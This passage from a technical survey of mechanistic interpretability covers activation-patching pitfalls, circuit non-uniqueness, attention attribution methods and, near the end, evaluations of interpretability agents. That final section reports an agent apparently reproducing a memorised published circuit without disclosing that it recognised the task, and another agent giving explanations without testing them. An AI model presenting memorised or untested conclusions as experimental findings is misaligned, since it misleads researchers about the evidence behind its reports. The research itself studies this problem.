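Heimersheim and Nanda compare this case to an AND gate, which needs both of its inputs. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. With random words as the counterfactual prompt, removal tests identify the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Restoring one part at a time identifies only the neuron, because its original output already reflects all the earlier steps.

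For induction, whether this problem arises depends on the counterfactual prompt. D B C A changes the label at B but not the query for A, so restoring the label restores the match. If we use D B C E instead, which changes both, putting the label "A" back at position 2 does nothing because the query now holds E. We could then wrongly conclude that the label is irrelevant. We can catch this error by running all four combinations of original and counterfactual query and key. If the effect of changing both differs from the sum of the effects of changing each alone, the signals interact, and we can't describe their contributions by giving each a percentage.

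Normalised scores make the mistake easier. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that rate answers, scales patching effects so that 1 means a patch removed the model's whole preference. If that preference depends on the product of two components, both can score 1.

*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) traces how a small transformer applies a rule from its prompt to new symbols. The prompt might state that B means blue and D means pink, and that "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The model has to apply S to other symbols. The head that produces the answer matches a position in its query with a position in its key.

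The journal version, *Circuit explained* (2026), describes two tests for finding the heads that supply each input. The keep-one test replaces all direct inputs to the receiver with averages, except the input from one head. The ablate-one test replaces the input from one head and keeps the rest. For the key, the keep-one test led to two heads that act one after the other. For the query, no head was enough by itself. The ablate-one test then identified two heads, one that supplies the position of an argument and one that supplies the position of the function symbol. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model compares these positions to work out the argument's place in the rule.

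They also explain when each test fails. The keep-one test finds no dominant head if the receiver needs two kinds of information from two heads. Ablating one head has no visible effect if several heads supply the same information, because the others still deliver it. They used the keep-one test by default and switched to the ablate-one test when they found no dominant head. Running both every time would be safer, since a dominant head in the keep-one test may still have several substitutes.

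### Signals that can stand in for each other

The earlier head that uses both the label and the pointer adds 4 to the score of B for each. Removing one signal lowers the weight on B only from 0.999 to 0.95, while removing both lowers it to 0.25. Each single removal therefore accounts for 7 percent of the total fall, but restoring either signal to a run without them recovers 93 percent. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an OR gate, and here restoring signals, rather than removing them one at a time, finds both parts.

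| What we measure | Removing one signal | Restoring one signal |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a query of 2 and a key of 2 | 100% for each | 0% for each |
| Attention weight, with two routes that each add 4 | 7% for each | 93% for each |
| Score, with two routes that each add 4 | 50% for each | 50% for each |

The last two rows describe the same head. Measuring the score before the softmax avoids the problem of saturation. But if a second component supplies the same information only when the first one fails, the score itself may not change, and we have to remove both components together.

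Trained models contain a good deal of redundancy. Singh and colleagues trained a small induction model with eight heads in its second layer, then removed these heads one at a time. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy to around 98 percent, and removing any other head hardly changed it. When they removed all seven of the others and kept the strongest, accuracy was again around 98 percent. So either the strongest head or the other seven together can do nearly the whole task.

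These two accuracies show that a researcher who removed only single heads would have dismissed almost every induction head in the model. They can't establish Singh and colleagues' claim that the heads' effects are additive, because two contributions of 98 percent can't add up when accuracy is capped at 100.

The team also trained the model from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head switched on. Each of the eight heads learned the task on its own, though more slowly than the full set. In further experiments they clamped activations, holding them at chosen values throughout training. This revealed three subcircuits whose interaction may explain why induction appears so suddenly. The evidence for overlap came from removals in the finished model, not from clamping.

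In the rule-learning model of Tang and colleagues, removing any single head also did little damage. They then froze the output head's query and swapped the position information of two symbols on its way to the head's key. The head's attention moved to the other colour, as they had predicted, while random shuffles of the positions did not have this effect. Accuracy fell only from 94 to 76 percent, partly because two other heads also contribute to the answer. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would therefore have underestimated how strongly the route affects the head's attention.

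### Repair after the damage

The induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied overlap in the intact model, whereas a backup head contributes little until another component is disabled. Wang and colleagues found backup name movers in GPT-2 Small, which start to promote the right name when an experimenter removes the main ones. McGrath and colleagues called this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda report that, in McGrath and colleagues' study, later components made up for about 70 percent of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 1 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.3.

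We can measure the repair by running the removal twice, once with the later heads frozen at their original outputs and once with them free to change. For a claim about a route, it also helps to measure the induction head's attention directly. The induction head computes its attention before any later head runs, so later heads can't repair it. But a second previous-token head could still supply the same label to the same key, and freezing later heads wouldn't reveal that.

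In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a hidden dependence on three connections in GPT-2, using Wang and colleagues' two-name task. The connections form a chain from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from there to the value of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of them from the otherwise intact model left accuracy at 99.8 or 99.9 percent, but removing any two cut it to about 31 percent.

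Removing only one connection at a time would have made all three look irrelevant. But self-repair doesn't fully explain the results. If the connections formed a simple chain, a second cut should change nothing after the first. The connections must therefore do more than pass one signal along, or replacing them with zeros must itself cause damage. The double removals also seem to push the model towards the wrong name, because accuracy was 31 percent, well below the 50 percent we would expect if the model had only lost the information.

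### What to put in the signal's place

To remove a signal, we have to replace it with something else. Researchers have used zeros, the signal's average over many texts, its original value with random noise added, and its value from another prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) summarises the causal scrubbing team's objection that zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it could really produce.

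A zero is neutral only if the signal's usual values centre on zero. Suppose all four positions in A B C A carry a label, and every label adds the same fixed amount to its position's score, whichever token it names. The fixed part normally cancels in the softmax. If we set the label at B to zero, we remove the fixed part there but not at the other positions:

| Fixed part of every label | Original weight on B | Label at B set to zero | Label at B replaced with "D" |
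|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the head finds B entirely through the label, yet zeroing the label barely changes the head's attention. In the top row, zeroing it makes the head attend to B less than to the other positions. A weight on B well below 0.25 is a warning sign, because removing a match should leave B with no less attention than the other positions.

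Replacing the label with an average label would keep the fixed part and give the right answer in this example. But averaging the labels of many unrelated tokens cancels most of their content, and the result may be a short vector that no real token produces. Layer normalisation then rescales the stream, so a short replacement also amplifies the other signals in it.

Noise is harder to control. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than the original study used, a model could still recover the right completion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* warns that noise unlike the model's training data could produce illusory results. It also reports that which components seem to matter depends on which token is corrupted. On the two-name task, changing the second "John" can make different components seem important than changing the first "John" or "Mary"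 does.

Values from another prompt are the best default, but their combination with the existing values may be unrealistic even when each value is realistic by itself. After we patch the label "D" into the key at B, the rest of the stream at that position still comes from a text with A before B. The new value also brings in false information, so the measured change mixes the loss of the old signal with the effect of the new one.

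The choice of replacement value can change which parts of a model seem important, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found for head 5.6 in GPT-2. Chen and colleagues found a larger difference with ACDC, an algorithm that goes through a model's connections and discards those whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. On the two-name task, at the same threshold, ACDC kept an average of 353 connections when it used values from other prompts as replacements and 2,195 when it used zeros. The larger circuits were slightly less accurate, at 87.5 percent compared with 90.75 percent.

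Off-distribution damage can even look like recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a counterfactual run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so any patch that disrupts the model brings the scores of the two answers closer together. For example, on the counterfactual prompt B A C A, the head attends to position 3 with a weight of 0.95. If a patch from A B C A only spreads the head's attention evenly, the difference in weight between positions 2 and 3 moves from −0.93 to 0. That is halfway to its value of +0.93 on A B C A, so we might report 50 percent recovery. We can catch the mistake by checking the two weights separately, because position 2 has a weight of only 0.25, the same as every other position.

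### Directions the model never uses by itself

Researchers often want to patch only part of a vector, such as the direction that seems to hold the label. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such a patch can activate a dormant pathway and mislead them about the mechanism. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen.

Suppose the first coordinate of a vector holds the information we are studying, but no later component reads it. Later components read the second coordinate, which is always 0 on real text. The vector is (1, 0) in the original run and (−1, 0) in the counterfactual run. Replacing the whole vector changes nothing downstream, because the second coordinate stays at 0. Now replace only the part that lies along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

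$$(1,0) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)v = (1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1)$$

The second coordinate is now −1, so the patch changes the output. The direction $v$ combines a coordinate that carries the information with one that controls the output, so an algorithm that searches for the direction with the largest effect could easily pick it, even though the model never connects the two coordinates by itself.

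The same error could produce false evidence for the pointer account. If an induction head's query could respond to a position that no earlier head normally supplies, patching a mixed direction might supply one and move the head's attention. To test for this, we can also replace the entire vector. We should be suspicious if replacing part of the vector has a large effect but replacing all of it has none. We can also check whether the part of the direction that affects later components varies on ordinary text.

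*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) summarises one argument from a 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues, that explanations found by searching for directions still let researchers predict and control the model. That is a good answer if the aim is control. It doesn't establish which route a head uses on ordinary text, since a patch can control the head through a route it never uses on such text.

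### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even if a proposed circuit passes an experiment that avoids all these errors, another circuit might pass too. Méloux and colleagues tested for this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

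The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran each of its possible subnetworks alone, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. On average, 535.8 interpretations per subnetwork were consistent with its activations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. A mapping between steps and neurons was perfect if changing those neurons always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

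The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and the paper questions whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

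XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so it constrains an explanation much less than language does. Language models also have to perform many tasks, which should constrain explanations further, but they are far larger. Méloux and colleagues don't claim that their numbers carry over to language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

Published circuits in transformers have had mixed results in statistical tests. In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, examined six circuits. Researchers had built two of these into models by hand and discovered the other four in trained transformers. The tests asked three things:

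- whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other
- whether the model's performance is unrelated to that of the parts left over when we remove the circuit
- whether every connection in the circuit matters more than a connection on a randomly added path

The hand-built circuits behaved as expected. Of the discovered circuits, the induction circuit passed the last two tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the last. The circuit for the two-name task and one for comparing years failed all three tests. About 20 percent of the connections in the two-name circuit and about half of those in the year circuit could be removed with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

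The two-name and year circuits still matched the model better than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. The induction circuit's success calls for some caution, because a circuit passes the test of leftover parts when the data show no significant relationship, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their test would miss a real one.

They also found that removing a circuit can do more damage than removing the whole model. This happened for the two-name and year circuits when the replacement values came from other prompts, but not when they were zeros. One possible reason is that some heads outside the circuit work against the right answer and keep running when only the circuit is removed. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore a poor measure of its quality.

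### Non-uniqueness in language models

Later work has looked for the same problem in larger models. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report that a component's measured effect varies widely between inputs, and that small changes in data or settings produce very different circuits. Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for alternative circuits. They used a trained search to find a circuit in GPT-2 that performs the two-name task with everything else set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, got every example right and shared only 96 connections.

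Chen and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms exist side by side and, unlike backup heads, are active in normal operation, but their evidence doesn't establish this. A dormant backup could also perform the task when everything else is switched off. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 percent, even though the second circuit lost only the 96 connections it shares with the first. Either those shared connections are essential or other parts of the model interfere with the second circuit, and neither possibility fits two independent mechanisms.

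The three connections through head 10.7 also form a tiny circuit, which chose the right name 86.7 percent of the time by itself. Wang and colleagues had identified 10.7 as a head that normally makes the right name less likely. In the tiny circuit, its query and key receive no input, so it should attend evenly to the whole sentence. It would then suppress "John" more than "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. If this explanation is correct, the circuit gets the right answer by a method the intact model doesn't use.

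Chen and colleagues also report that no part of this circuit is indispensable, because they found good circuits without it when they treated the two word orders as separate tasks. But within one word order, the correct name is always in the same position, so a circuit could pass the test by copying the name from that position, without detecting which name was repeated.

When a search can choose among so many connections, we also need to know what it would find by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the same method on randomised versions of the network, which keep the architecture but destroy the computation. If $B$ is the number of randomised networks and $n$ is how many of them score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

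$$\hat p = \frac{1 + n}{1 + B}$$

If none of 99 randomised networks does as well as the trained one, the p-value is 0.01. A low p-value would show that the result depends on what the network has learned, but it wouldn't single out one circuit among several that the trained network supports.

It is also useful to compare the damage to an unrelated task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that removing one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit, largely because the circuits contained the same MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, but only a small fraction of their neurons recurred from one example to the next.

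We can check whether two circuits that look different also work differently by testing each on the other's inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this for variants of the same task. Both circuits worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs, which suggests that one task can involve several mechanisms.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) got a different result for copying, the task closest to induction. Each prompt gave five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. Using words from different frequency ranges, they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with ACDC. The circuits differed in structure but worked across all the ranges. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most ranges gave at least 99 percent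 of the full circuits' performance. As a check, the team trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

They also found that a common way of scoring circuits hides such differences. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component, even those the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The method is nearly useless for testing a claim about a route, because it leaves a previous-token head connected to every input of every later head.

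Even the stricter score does not test the key-route account here. Makou and colleagues report connection counts that are consistent with a graph in which each connection enters a head as a whole, not separately through the query, key or value. Their counterfactual prompts also changed only the second copy of the five words. The label on the target word comes from the first copy, so it was identical in both prompts, and replacing it changed nothing. A circuit could therefore omit the path that carries this label to the induction head's key and still copy perfectly. To test that path, the counterfactual prompt would have to change the word just before the target.

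## Applying the tests to larger models and automated research

A model with two layers of eight heads has 64 pairs of an earlier and a later head. Each pair can communicate through the later head's query, key or value, which makes 192 connections, and a researcher can patch all of them. GPT-2 Small has 28,512 such connections. Llama-3 8B, with 32 layers of 32 heads, has about 1.5 million if we count every head's key and value separately.

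*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) reports that patching every attention head into a single receiver typically took two hours on one GPU. The paper's main model, Gemma-2 9B, has 672 heads. At that speed, patching each connection between two heads once would take roughly 80 days for a single set of prompts. Patching redundant heads in groups would add to that time.

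Faster computers would solve only part of the problem, because we also need a way to find out which signals are worth testing before we patch anything. In A B C A, the label at B is a copy of one token, but in a deep model, an MLP between the two heads might combine "the previous token was Aunt" with "this is a first name" and write "this is the name of an aunt". The later head could match any of these signals, or several at once.

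### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed such a method and applied it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Attribution graphs are diagrams of how features in a model influence one another. Anthropic's earlier graphs held the attention patterns fixed, so they could show that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", but not why it attended there.

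The new method first uses a sparse autoencoder to write the residual stream as a sum of features. Let $a_m$ be the activation of feature $m$ at the destination $i$, $a'_n$ the activation of feature $n$ at the source $j$, and $f_m$ and $f_n$ the features' directions:

$$x_i = \sum_m a_m f_m + b + \varepsilon, \qquad x_j = \sum_n a'_n f_n + b + \varepsilon'$$

Here $b$ is a constant bias, and $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ as before, the attention score becomes

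$$x_i^\top M x_j = \sum_{m,n} a_m\, a'_n\, f_m^\top M f_n + \text{terms containing } b,\ \varepsilon \text{ or } \varepsilon'$$

Each term of the sum is a QK attribution (Q for query, K for key), which is large when both features are active and the head's matrices match their directions. In rotary models, $M$ also depends on the distance between the two positions. Expanding a score by component shows which earlier heads wrote the information, while QK attributions show its content, which many components may have written together.

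One of the prompts was "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" features in the query interact with "token after 'Mary'" features in the key. Separately, "name of aunt or uncle" features in the query interact with the same features in the key. The cross terms were weak. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers, where each entry multiplies the two activations by the strength of the match:

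| | Key: "token after 'Mary'" (activation 1) | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" (activation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" (activation 2) | 2 × 1 × 1.2 = 2.4 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| Query: "name of aunt or uncle" (activation 1) | 1 × 1 × (−0.1) = −0.1 | 1 × 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 |

The terms add up to 4, so "Sue" would get a weight of 0.95 if the other three positions had scores of 0. Removing "token after 'Mary'" from the key would lower the score by 2.3, which would reduce the weight to 0.65.

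The 2.4 comes from the kind of match the key-route account describes. The 1.5 comes from a match between categories. Its query side needs more than the current token, because the word "Mary" alone doesn't identify an aunt. An earlier component probably brought that information from "Aunt". If so, earlier heads influence the attention through both the query and the key.

A large term doesn't always explain why a head attended more to one position than another. The first "Mary" is also an aunt's name. If the aunt-name feature is equally active there, that position gets 1.7 from the right-hand column, just as "Sue" does. The category match would then give "Sue" an advantage over a word like "sad" but not over "Mary". We therefore have to compare the terms at competing positions. The method computes these terms, including negative ones, for every position, but Kamath and colleagues still have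 to look for the important inhibitory terms by hand.

### Which attributions Anthropic tested

A simpler prompt ends "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", after an earlier mention of Aunt Sally, and the model continues with "Sally". To find the heads responsible, Kamath and colleagues computed how much each head contributed to the influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ in the next layer:

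$$a_s\, a_t\, (v_t^\top W_{OV}\, v_s)\, A_{ij}$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the features' directions and $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight. They compare adjacent layers because the number of chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them.

The heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the prompt seemed to attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. To test this, the team selected between 3 and 10 percent of the model's heads and scaled down the aunt-name features at "Sally", but only in the inputs to those heads' queries and keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead. The values were unchanged, so the features must have acted through attention. General damage is a less likely explanation because the new predictions were still sensible. The large number of heads probably reflects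 redundancy, since fewer than half as many were enough when the team froze the attention of the others.

The analysis also suggests that "Sally" gets its label, a "last token was Aunt" feature, from a group of earlier heads that connect "Aunt" features to it. Their attention scores come mostly from "first name" features in the query and "title preceding a name" features in the key. These heads act like a previous-token head, but they seem to find the title at least partly by its meaning. Position presumably matters too, because "Sally" should attend to the nearest title when a text has several titled names, but Kamath and colleagues leave that question open.

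| Finding | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heads find "Sally" through aunt-name features in the key | Scaled those features down in the key | The model stopped repeating "Sally" |
| Earlier heads find "Aunt" by matching first names with titles | None | Attribution only |
| Two separate matches lead to "Sue" | None | Attribution only |
| "Opposite" features in the query help the model give the French antonym of "petit" | Scaled them down in the query | The model began to predict "petit" and its synonyms |
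| "Correct answer" features in the key attract attention in a multiple-choice question | Reduced them at the right option and added them to a wrong one | The model's answer changed |
| Some heads check whether a banana is yellow by matching the colour with "banana" | Replaced "yellow" with "red" in the query | The answer changed from "Yes" to "No" |
| The same heads check whether 18 + 5 = 23 | None | Attribution and attention patterns only |

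The banana test is especially convincing because the predicted changes were opposite in two groups of heads. After the replacement, heads that respond to a fitting colour attended less to "banana", and heads that respond to a wrong colour attended more. It's hard to see how general damage would cause both changes.

Even the tested findings don't identify a complete route. The steering experiments show that certain content matters in a query or a key, but not which component wrote it there. In the multiple-choice example, the team couldn't fully trace where the "correct answer" features came from, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

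### Tracing paths backward in one pass

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, approach the problem from the other side, by asking which components sent the information. Their method, UNPACK, needs no autoencoders and no second prompt. After a single run of the model, it works backward from the predicted token:

1. Each component gets credit for how much it raised the score of that token.
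2. A head's credit is divided among its source positions, according to how much each contributed to the head's output.
3. Each position's share is split into three equal parts, for the query, the key and the value.
4. The key's part goes to the components that wrote at the source, in proportion to what each added to the attention score. The query's part goes to those that wrote at the destination in the same way, and the value's part goes to those that built the value.
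5. The procedure repeats until the credit reaches the embeddings.

MLPs work similarly, with neurons in place of source positions. The equal split in step 3 is chosen, not measured, so UNPACK can rank the heads that write to a key but can't determine whether the later head depends more on its key or its query.

The researchers compared UNPACK with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 Small for sentences with one repeated name. On 100 prompts, they started from the heads in the first column and ranked all earlier heads, except those in the first layer:

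| Receiving heads | Input | Sending heads | Median rank | Share of cases where UNPACK found them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Query | Inhibition heads | 1 | 100% |
| Name movers | Key | Inhibition heads | 10 | 48% |
| Inhibition heads | Value | Duplicate-token heads | 1 | 95% |
| Inhibition heads | Value | Induction heads | 2 | 96% |
| Induction heads | Key | Previous-token heads | 3 | 98% |
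| Induction heads | Query | Duplicate-token heads | 1 | 100% |

The method recovers the published connections well, including the inhibition heads' preference for the query. The connection in the last row is more surprising, because the pointer account depends on it, but Wang and colleagues found no significant effect when they patched the induction heads' queries.

There are at least three possible explanations. The duplicate-token heads may send a real pointer that Wang and colleagues missed because they patched one sender at a time. They may instead send an extra copy of the current token, as some first-layer heads did in Redwood Research's two-layer model. Or they may add to the attention score without affecting where the induction head attends.

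The last possibility follows from how UNPACK assigns credit. Suppose a label adds 4 to the score at position B and another component adds 6 at all four positions, so the scores are 10, 6, 6 and 6. At B, UNPACK would assign 60 percent of the key's credit to the other component, even though removing that component would leave the attention weights unchanged. The same can happen in the query.

A similar effect may explain why first-layer heads got high credit on every prompt. When the researchers included them, the previous-token heads fell from third to seventh place among the inputs to the induction heads' keys. To separate such constant contributions from task-specific ones, they compared the original prompts with prompts containing three different names. The known circuit components in layers 2 to 6 then appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the published connections, while first-layer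 heads appeared almost as often as before.

This comparison doesn't show whether duplicate-token head 3.0 sends a pointer (a position) or a copy of the token. Without a repeated name, the share of the induction heads' credit that went to head 3.0 fell by 92 percent. We would expect this in either case, because there is no earlier occurrence of the name for the head to find.

In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, UNPACK's scores also predicted how much damage ablations caused. Within layers, the rank correlations for attention were between 0.72 and 0.86. But these ablations removed a component from the input to every later attention layer, which changed queries, keys and values together. The results therefore support the ranking of components but don't test the branch labels.

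We would have to patch the route in the last row of the table before treating it as tested. We could replace the outputs of all the duplicate-token heads at once, only in the induction heads' queries, with their outputs on sentences where the first two names are swapped. This would change the position a pointer indicates, but not a copy of the repeated name. We should also patch a random sample of connections with low credit to learn which routes UNPACK misses. Chen and colleagues likewise describe their method as a complement to intervention.

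### Induction of a function

Ye and colleagues patched a large model. They gave it sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=", to see whether it would output 7. All six models they tried, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned the pattern to some extent and improved with more examples.

For the circuit analysis, they used 100 prompts with four examples each in Gemma-2 9B. The counterfactual prompts had ordinary sums in place of the altered ones. They copied activations from the ordinary run into the off-by-one run and measured how far the model's preference moved back from 7 to 6. A complete return would be −100 percent. Ten heads had a direct effect of more than 2 percent on the output. Six of these attended from the last equals sign to the answers in the examples, and head 39.7 had an effect of −27 percent.

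The team then patched earlier heads into the values of these six "function induction" heads and found eight heads that attend from each answer to the equals sign before it. These eight heads change what the function induction heads copy, which is probably a record that the answer was one higher than expected. Ordinary induction also has previous-token heads followed by heads that read what they wrote, but in the key-route account, the previous-token head helps the induction head find its target. Groups of heads similar to the ones the team found also appeared in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral.

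Further tests used 16 examples, with which the model was right 86 percent of the time:

| Intervention | Off-by-one answers | Ordinary sums |
|---|---|---|
| Function induction heads replaced with their outputs on ordinary sums | 0% | 100% |
| Previous-token heads replaced in the same way | 4% | 96% |
| Eight random heads replaced in the same way | 89% | 9% |

The six heads also seem to each perform part of the computation. When the researchers added the heads' outputs to an unrelated prompt, one raised the score of the next number and another favoured all larger digits. Together with three weaker heads, they had roughly the effect of adding one.

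The proposed circuit recovered 78.4 percent of the full model's performance, but that number makes the circuit look better than it is. The score for the ordinary sum minus the score for the off-by-one answer was 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on off-by-one prompts. With only the circuit working, the difference was 0.56. That is most of the way from 7.17 to −1.26, but it is still positive, which means the circuit favoured the ordinary sum on average.

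The study gives good evidence for a route through the value, but it doesn't separate all three inputs. It leaves open how the function induction heads locate the answers, and Ye and colleagues leave the query-key circuit to future work. One natural guess is that the heads attend to positions whose previous token is an equals sign, which would be ordinary induction through the key.

We could not have detected this with the original prompts. Every answer follows an equals sign in both the ordinary and the off-by-one prompts, so patching between them would leave such a label unchanged. A better counterfactual would put an arrow before each example's answer, and we would patch only the resulting label into the keys.

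### Removing induction heads from large models

Many studies of large models don't trace connections. For example, Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed induction heads from Llama-3 8B and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304 heads. They ranked the heads by a version of the induction score, using random sequences repeated four times, and replaced the outputs of the top heads with averages.

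In one task, the model saw ten labelled examples and then had to decide whether four letters alternated, as in "X H X H". The labels were "Foo" and "Bar", so their meanings gave no help. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| | Llama-3 8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 3% of induction heads removed | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Induction attention blocked in those heads | 58.7% | 61.2% |
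| Random 3% of heads removed | 79.7% | 84.1% |

The random heads came from the same layers, so damage to important layers alone doesn't explain the larger drop. This is strong evidence that the selected heads matter for learning from examples. The third row shows that they matter because of where they attend. In that experiment, the heads kept working but could no longer attend to tokens that had followed similar ones. This hurt InternLM2 more than removing the heads did, perhaps because softmax moved the blocked attention elsewhere and the heads copied the wrong information.

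Neither experiment tests how the heads find those tokens. The block acts on the attention score after the model has combined the query and key, so it would have the same effect on a head that uses a label and on one that uses a pointer. Crosbie and Shutova call their heads "behavioural" induction heads and note that a true induction head needs mechanistic verification. Citing the drop to 51.5 percent as confirmation of the key-route account would use a test of the second claim as evidence for the fourth.

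### When an agent already knows the answer

Researchers have begun to give this work to agents, language models that plan and run experiments by themselves. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one on Claude Opus 4.1. It was given the components of a known circuit and had to work out what each one does. It could inspect attention patterns, translate a component's output into likely words, and patch activations. Across six published circuits, it made 6,382 tool calls, and its explanations agreed fairly well with those of human experts. But a simpler system that received one fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about equally well.

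The team then asked Claude to describe the two-name circuit in GPT-2 Small without running anything. It listed the three main name movers and the four inhibition heads by layer and number, exactly as in the 2022 paper. GPT-5, which judged the agent's explanations, gave an equally fluent but less accurate description. It wrongly named 7.6 as an inhibition head. It also described the inhibition heads mainly as directly lowering the repeated name's score, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that they act through the name movers' queries.

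During the analysis itself, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations used different terms from the paper's and contained mistakes, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that Claude was relying on memory of the paper.

This is why even a correct explanation from an agent may not be evidence that the agent tested it. If an agent would give the published explanation whatever its experiments showed, reading that explanation shouldn't change how likely we think it is to be true. The explanation may well be true, but the evidence for it is still the patching from 2022. We also can't infer that the agent would succeed on a circuit nobody has described.

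To test how much the agent relied on its results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with randomly shuffled versions. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled part exceeded 70 percent, then fell sharply. The drop shows that the agent didn't rely on memory alone. The earlier stability could reflect memory, or the agent could still have been reading the pattern in the mixed results. With 70 percent shuffling, an attention weight of 0.9 on the right name shrinks to about 0.27, while a random position gets about 0.63. But the random position varies between prompts, so an agent could still identify the right name because it keeps recurring.

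Published explanations are also an imperfect standard for grading agents. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. An agent graded against that label would have lost marks for reasonably rejecting it.

Haklay and colleagues propose an evaluation that doesn't use human explanations. If an agent groups two heads together because they do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the query and key weights of two heads, then separately the value and output weights, and measure the change in the predicted probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

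$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when distances are small within groups and large between them. For the two-name circuit in GPT-2 Small, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28.

The measure has the advantage of testing the model instead of comparing texts. But it scores only the groups, so an agent could exchange the descriptions of two groups without lowering its score. An agent that remembered the published groups would still score 0.21. The measure also can't evaluate a claim about routes, because it swaps query and key weights together. The agent couldn't have tested such a claim either, since its patching tool replaced a component's whole output. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a first step that doesn't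 solve all the problems they found.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduced the role of memory by using 84 small circuits from transformers trained to follow known programs, and by leaving out the two-name task, which agents might remember. The program determines the correct role of each component. They also built an agent, HYVE, that has to observe a component, state a hypothesis and then test it by intervention.

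On 31 of the tasks, HYVE and Claude Code, a general coding agent running on the same underlying model, each described the overall task correctly 76.7 percent of the time. But Claude Code intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it never loaded the model and guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs. An untested explanation can therefore be right even when it doesn't draw on memory of published work.

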